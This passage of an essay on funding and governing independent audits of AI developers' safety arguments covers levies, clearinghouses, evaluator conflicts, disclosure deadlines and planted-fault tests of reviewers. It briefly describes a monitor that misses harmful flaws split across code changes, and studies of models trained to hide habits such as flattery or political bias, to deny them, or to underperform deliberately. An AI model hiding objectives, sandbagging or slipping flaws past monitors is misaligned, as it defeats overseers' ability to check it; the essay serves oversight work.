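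Governments have more money and can combine it with a legal right of access. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But a government may want its AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or may be a major customer of the developer under review. The money should therefore go through a body that has a budget fixed for several years and that officials can't punish for an unwelcome report.

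Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The people who paid for the inspections owned the boilers and could lose their own buildings in an explosion.

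An AI insurer would pay for a review only as much as it expected the review to save in claims. Suppose a policy covers losses up to $50 million, and a review would lower the yearly chance of a full claim from 3 to 2 percent. The insurer would save $500,000 a year on average and could offer the developer a discount of up to that amount. The discount would cover a basic $300,000 audit, but not one that cost $1 million. Koivula and Tlaie add that clear liability laws are necessary, since an insurer saves nothing by preventing harm for which its client isn't liable. They also warn that the global scale of some AI risks makes them harder to insure than car accidents.

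Business customers can refuse to buy a model that nobody has audited. The Decoder reports that pressure from these customers and from insurers could push developers toward outside audits even if no government requires them. A customer that demands an audit should have some say in who performs it, because a contract clause such as "the supplier will obtain an independent audit" would let the supplier hire the most lenient reviewer available.

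### Pledges with a refund

Customers who want a review but are afraid of being the only ones to pay can make conditional pledges. An organizer collects the money and refunds everyone if the total falls short of a target. In the earlier invented example, a $1 million review was worth $100,000 to each of 30 parties. The organizer could ask each party for $50,000 and order the review once 20 have pledged.

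Refunds don't completely prevent free-riding, because a customer who expects 20 others to pledge can still let them pay. The organizer could remove this temptation by requiring all 30 to pledge about $33,000 each, but then one refusal would stop the review. Even if each party had a 90 percent chance of pledging, all 30 would do so only about 4 percent of the time.

The organizer could instead keep the target at 20 and promise that, if the campaign fails, everyone who pledged will get $2,000. Even a customer who expects failure then has a reason to pledge. At most 19 people could collect, so the promise would cost no more than $38,000. Economists call this a dominant assurance contract. It suits a single review that a known group of customers wants, but is much less suitable for funding scrutiny of the risk of rare disasters that would mostly harm people who have never heard of the developer.

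### A levy on developers' spending

A levy can raise far more money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In July 2025 they put the top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so the payments would be

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

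They compare these sums to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The payments rise automatically with spending, by $50 million for every extra $100 billion. A company that spent $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the assessors, set their minimum qualifications and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already has a smaller AI Safety Fund, could provide the first money. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI. Both organizations grade developers, so they might benefit from more money for assessments.

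At first the levy might raise more than evaluators could sensibly spend. In the earlier example, the whole field could supply 150 person-years of auditing, which would cost $54 million at $30,000 per person-month. A single company that spent $108 billion would owe that much. The fund could use the surplus to train reviewers and build testing tools, or start with a lower rate.

The fund should also keep a reserve. If participation is voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessment can threaten to leave, which gives it back some of the power it would have if it decided whether to renew the reviewer's contract. That threat would be serious if the company supplied a third of the fund's budget. The fund could ignore the threat if it had three years of spending in the bank, or if its members had signed binding ten-year agreements.

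Capital spending may also be the wrong basis for a levy. A developer that rents its computers might have little capital spending, while the company that owns them would pay the levy on data centers that many developers use. A levy on the cost of the computing used to train and run a developer's models would be fairer, though the fund would need someone to verify the figures.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

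The Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 that a federal clearinghouse assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opted in. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms. The money would also help new firms enter the market, which matters because assignment works badly with only a few auditors.

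The proposal relies on private auditors partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions. The Federation argues that these decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence over the agencies has grown. It therefore wants Congress to make sure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors. But a clearinghouse would be exposed to the same partisan influence. An administration that wanted lenient audits could appoint someone who accredited only lenient auditors, and assigning auditors at random from that list would not help.

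| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat's experiment | A central pool | Researchers, at random | Researchers |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| METR's work at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Either side |
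| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers together | The fund | The fund |
| The Federation's clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |

Voluntary fees are the weakest part of the plan because the companies that most need an audit may decline to join, as happens with other kinds of voluntary review. Congress could make the fees compulsory, or the government could refuse to buy models from companies that don't join.

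The clearinghouse would also need detailed rules for assigning auditors. It could exclude those with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise, then draw one of the rest at random. A developer might reasonably object to an auditor with a record of leaking secrets, so the rules could allow one objection per audit, with a published reason. Unlimited objections would soon let the developer choose its own auditor again.

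A badly designed system could leave the public worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company could cite an official assignment as proof that its audit was impartial, even if the system's rules had kept the auditor from asking difficult questions.

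### Evaluators' own conflicts of interest

Keeping developers' money out doesn't necessarily convince the public that an evaluator is independent. METR, which has one of the stricter policies, reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier, looser policy under which METR was open to donations from some of these employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as the donations made up less than half of its funding.

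METR's free use of developers' models could still expose it to pressure, because the access saves money and losing it would be a problem. This would matter less if all qualified evaluators had a right to free access. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the EU's voluntary code already calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing.

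The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from people who work at AI companies. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to The Decoder. Their gifts would be more worrying if AVERI judged their employers itself.

Bak-Coleman argued in November 2026 that the whole field has a deeper problem, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and people move between all three. For example, a co-founder of the evaluator Guidelight had worked for OpenAI, for a charity linked to effective altruism and for research groups funded by the movement. A METR board member had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if investors in oil companies had paid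 for the groups that judged those companies.

Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a conflict. Bak-Coleman doubts that many of these organizations would pass, but the argument is about how the field is organized and how it looks. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a verdict that a donor or former employer changed. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was also awkward for the company. But outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind that assessment, so appearances matter more than they would if anyone could check the work.

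Three evaluators with the same main donor may all neglect the same subject because none of them could get money to study it. A funder who hired all three would then get less variety than expected. Bias could go in either direction. Some critics fear that evaluators will be too gentle with their friends at AI companies, while others fear that donors who worry about AI catastrophe will reward alarming reports.

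Personal ties add to these doubts. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

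AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models. This is largely true, since someone who has built a monitor at one company will know where to look for weaknesses in another's. But while the shortage of experts is a reason to hire former employees, it doesn't follow that they should review their former employers.

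Suppose only 20 people can assess a particular danger, and 12 of them used to work at one of four developers, three at each. Excluding all former employees would leave eight reviewers, while excluding them only from reviews of their own former employer would leave 17 for each developer. This narrower rule should also cover spouses and anyone who owns shares in the developer or a close rival. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so a promise to sell may not remove the conflict before the review begins.

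Some ties will remain under any workable rule, and the reviewer should list them in the published report. METR promises to disclose conflicts it can't avoid. But an evaluator can't easily guess what a reasonable outsider would think of its friends and donors. Before assigning a review, a funder could show the list of ties to a few people with no connection to the field, such as a retired judge or an accident investigator, and ask whether they would still trust the verdict.

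## Judging the findings and getting an answer from the developer

An independent reviewer can still be wrong, and a developer can ignore valid findings. Before a review starts, the funder should therefore settle how it will check the findings and what the developer must do about those it confirms.

### From a finding to a recorded change

1. Confirm the finding. Someone other than the reviewer repeats the test, or rereads the step of the argument that the reviewer attacked.
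2. Grade it by how much it changes the argument's conclusion.
3. Let the developer correct facts. It gets a week or two to point out mistakes, with evidence, but can't edit the conclusions.
4. Require a written answer by a set date. For each serious finding, the developer either says what it will change, explains why it disagrees, or accepts the extra risk and names the executive who approved it.
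5. Publish the finding and the answer together.
6. Record what changed, and look again after six months in case the developer promised something and never did it.

Grading can take more work than confirming. Suppose a reviewer proves that the hypothetical developer's monitor misses every harmful flaw split across three changes. The developer had reported that the monitor misses 4 percent of flaws. If 10 percent of the flaws the model would write are split, the monitor really misses

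0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6 percent

If only 1 percent of the model's flaws are split, it misses about 5 percent. Suppose a flaw in the safety argument counts as serious under the contract when it at least doubles the estimated chance of harm. The flaw the reviewer found is then serious if more than about 4 percent of the model's flaws would be split, and the reviewer's demonstration doesn't measure that share.

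### Who rules on a dispute

The developer knows the system best, and it may be the only party that can say whether engineers have already fixed a fault. But it is judging its own work, so it will tend to call awkward objections unrealistic or out of scope. It will often do so sincerely, because the people answering found the argument convincing when they wrote it.

A funder has the opposite bias. It is likely to side with the reviewer it hired, because it has paid for findings and may want to show its board some. It may also lack the expertise to tell whether an objection defeats the safety argument or is just well written.

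A panel of outside experts can avoid both problems, though it is slow and its members may share the assumption in dispute. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, a majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But if all three learned the same mistaken method, the majority is no more reliable than a single judge. The funder and developer should agree on the panel before the review begins, when neither knows which judges would favor its side.

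A regulator can demand evidence and enforce its ruling. But it has to decide whether the developer broke a rule, and a weak safety argument may not break any. A regulator that has already allowed the model onto the market may also be reluctant to admit a mistake.

For most disputes, the best arrangement is probably a panel that first asks whether a quick test would settle the matter. In the example, the two sides could look at 500 of the model's real mistakes instead of arguing for weeks about how often it would split a flaw. Where no test is possible, each panelist should write down an estimate before hearing the others, and the panel should publish the range. The regulator can deal with developers that refuse to hand over evidence or to answer at all.

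### Deadlines in software security

Security researchers get companies to respond by setting a deadline after which they will publish what they found. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, gives the company responsible 90 days to fix each one. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline, which it can extend by 14 days if the company commits to finishing within that time.

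The team's researchers had previously let companies set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The other 60, or 3 percent, missed the deadline. Paganini's *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google* quotes an earlier report that put the average time to fix at about 52 days.

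These figures come from Google and have no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. They also cover only flaws that the team lists as new or fixed, not those that a company declined to fix. And the team has heard that some companies put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. If so, part of the gain came from making other researchers wait. Still, the change from fixes that took half a year to a 3 percent failure rate is large enough that deadlines probably account for some of it.

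When a company calls a report invalid or refuses to fix the flaw, Google Project Zero publishes the details anyway, with its own assessment of the company's answer. A funder could copy this rule so that a developer couldn't keep a finding from the public by rejecting it.

A funder could also copy a trial that Willis (2025), of the same team, announced. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the company, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. A safety funder could announce that a reviewer has sent a developer a serious finding and that the answer is due on June 1, so that customers know to ask about it.

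The comparison with Project Zero is weaker in two respects. A software company hurries partly because criminals may find the same hole, while an AI developer that leaves a weak argument unrepaired may mainly risk embarrassment. AI developers will probably disagree with their reviewers about how serious a flaw is, which software companies rarely do with Project Zero. A 90-day deadline is also useless for a model due out next month, so the answer for an unreleased model should be due before the release decision. For a model already in use, a funder might allow 30 days for a written answer and 90 for any new tests the developer promises.

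### What counts as a fix

A software company fixes a bug by changing the code. A developer with a weak safety argument has more choices, and several of them are legitimate. In the case of the split flaws, it could:

- supply the missing evidence, for example by examining 500 of the model's real mistakes and finding none that were split, which would make a true share above about 0.6 percent unlikely;
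- improve the safeguard, by having the monitor read related changes together;
- narrow the claim, by using the model only for changes that stand alone;
- raise its published estimate of the risk and have the people who approved the release decide again;
- withdraw the argument and hold back the model.

A developer doesn't fix the problem by deleting a disputed claim from its report if the conclusion still depends on it, or by promising to study the question while the model stays on sale. Correcting the report, as Anthropic did after METR's reviews, is worthwhile but isn't enough by itself.

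The reviewer should then test the fix with new material. If the developer improves its monitor using the reviewer's 50 split flaws, catching those same 50 proves little. Project Zero's researchers have several times found that a company's first fix was incomplete or created another security hole. A funder should therefore reserve part of the budget for a follow-up review. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case did not include one.

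### How many planted faults people find

All these steps start from what the reviewer found, but a report doesn't show how much the reviewer missed. The usual way to find out is to plant faults and count how many the reviewer catches.

In 1998 Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, 16 percent found no errors, half found two or fewer, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many errors they caught.

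Referees in Schroter and colleagues' larger test ten years later did little better, finding about three of nine major errors. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. In the one trial that timed them, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper.

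AI researchers have done no better. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University planted errors in three papers submitted to leading AI conferences. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) reports that one of 79 reviewers questioned the most blatant error, while 54 made no comment on that part of the paper. A paid team should do better than these volunteers, but a funder has no grounds to assume the team will find nearly every error.

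Other researchers have hidden the fault in an AI model instead of a document. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a publicly available model. Each had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering its users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. The test counted as a success if any guess was right.

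The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 percent with the best tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts. How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51 percent for the easiest group of models and 22 percent for the hardest. A red team's record on one kind of planted fault may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would find another kind.

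The investigator also often had the evidence and misread it. One model grew steadily more excitable during a conversation. The summaries described this plainly, but the investigator took it for flattery. Ten guesses would also be generous in a real review, because the developer would have to look into nine wrong suspicions to reach the right one.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention an exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another exercise, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

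### Testing a reviewer with planted faults

A funder can run such a test before awarding a large contract. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* similarly proposes that journals calibrate reviewers on test manuscripts. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) offer a good design to follow in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They made four copies of each scientific paper, left one unaltered and put four errors of different types into each of the other three. Across those three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. The unaltered copy shows how often a reviewer raises false alarms.

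The funder could test reviewers by planting 20 faults across several copies of a safety argument, either a published one or a realistic one it pays someone to write. It might delete an assumption, swap a test result for one from an older model, or state a conclusion more confidently than the evidence allows. Reviewers should know that some documents are tests, but not which ones. The funder should give a sealed list of the faults to a third party, and should never plant faults in a document that somebody will use to make a real decision.

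Suppose a team finds 12 of the 20 planted faults. Its estimated hit rate is 60 percent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If one argument in five has a serious flaw, a clean report from this team lowers the chance of such a flaw to 9 percent at a 60 percent hit rate, and to between 5 and 14 percent across the plausible range. Planting 100 faults would narrow the range for the hit rate to about 50 to 70 percent.

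The exercise depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones. The hypothetical developer assumed the same when it planted 200 flaws to test its monitor, and the funder should be just as suspicious of that assumption here. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to discard a first set of planted errors because AI systems found them too easily. Reusing mistakes from real safety arguments would help, as long as the reviewers haven't already read about them.

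### AI systems as reviewers

Planted errors have also become the standard test for AI reviewers, and in 2026 the best systems found most of the errors. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in eight fields. The best system found 71.6 percent of the errors, and six models combined found 83.3 percent. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the highest scores were 71 percent on astrophysics papers and 81 percent on machine-learning papers. These rates are far above those of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, although the papers and errors were different.

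The choice of system matters a great deal. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download. The models found 12 percent of the planted errors, or 22 percent when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, replacing a one-sentence request with detailed instructions raised one AI agent's detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. Even with those instructions, the agent opened none of the sources cited in the astrophysics papers, though it could have. A system that had to open them found 47 percent of the citation errors in those papers, while no other system found more than 27 percent. A funder who uses AI to review a safety argument should therefore require the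 AI to open the evidence behind every claim.

AI reviewers are good at spotting inconsistent numbers and contradictory statements, but worse at noticing what is missing. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This is a serious weakness for safety arguments, where a missing assumption can matter more than a wrong number. A cheap partial remedy is an ordinary program that compares two texts and lists everything a developer has dropped since its last report, though it can't list what the developer never thought of.

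None of these tests used a safety argument, and newer models may do better. Because different models miss different errors, a funder should use several models from different companies. That also avoids relying on Claude to judge Anthropic's argument or on GPT to judge OpenAI's.

Deciding what to do with all the objections is harder than producing them. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, for about 30 cents a paper. Litvak did not check how many of the comments on unplanted problems were right. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each comment, at about $188 an hour (the rate assumed earlier for professional reviewers), judging them would cost about $2,400 a paper, or 8,000 times as much as producing them.

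False alarms are only part of that burden. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10 percent of objections to the untouched papers were clearly false. But they had first excluded objections that were tentative or open to interpretation, which take the longest to judge. Objections to mathematics were false much more often, 30 percent of the time in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Users of Nguyen and colleagues' public review tool complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicking.

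In a trial, the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review for less than a dollar per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary survey in which people rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors but thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues. Only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and organizers who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

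At another conference, ICML, organizers randomly assigned reviewers either to a rule that allowed limited help from AI or to a ban on using it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found slightly longer reviews under the looser rule and almost no difference in which papers were accepted. This is weak evidence about AI's judgment, because even the looser rule forbade asking AI to evaluate a paper, and many reviewers in both groups broke their rule.

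Scientists report a similar shift in their own work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 of them and found that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. The scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify output. The maintainers of curl have a similar problem with their flood of AI-written bug reports. Safety reviewers will probably face a more severe version, because many of their objections can't be settled by running code.

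A funder can respond by moving money from finding objections to judging them. It could ask several AI systems for objections, have a different system merge duplicates and discard those that the document already answers, and pay an expert to judge the 20 that would change the conclusion most. The expert should also read a random sample of the discarded objections, since that system may have discarded the best ones.

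### Measuring whether the program works

The number of flaws found, the obvious measure of success, can fall even when developers and reviewers are both doing better work. Suppose reviewers examine 100 arguments a year. In the first year, 20 arguments have a serious flaw and reviewers find half of the flaws, so they find 10 and miss 10. Three years later, developers are more careful and only 10 arguments have a serious flaw. Reviewers have also improved and find 80 percent of the flaws, so they find 8 and miss 2.

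A target for flaws would also encourage reviewers to split one objection into five and to pick the sloppiest developers. Even an honest count says nothing about the response. In Gujarat, extra inspections produced more than twice as many citations and no clear fall in pollution. More useful measures are:

1. the reviewers' hit rate and false alarms on planted faults;
2. the share of serious findings that an outside judge upholds;
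3. the share that receive a reasoned answer by the deadline;
4. the number of decisions that changed, such as a delayed release or an added safeguard;
5. the share of fixes that pass a second test;
6. how often the same weakness returns in a later argument, from that developer or another;
7. the cost of each changed decision.

Developers and reviewers could game some of these as well. For instance, if judges uphold every finding, reviewers may be reporting only the safest ones and leaving out doubts they can't prove.

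A change in the developer's decisions is the most important result of a review and the hardest to credit to the program, because the developer might have changed its plans anyway. The funder can ask the developer to deposit its release plan with a third party before the review starts, then later compare the plan with what happened. If the funder chooses at random which arguments to review, it can also compare how often developers change their plans with and without a review. If they changed their plans for three of ten reviewed models and one of ten others, the difference could easily be chance, so the funder would need several years of results before it could say much about the program's effect.
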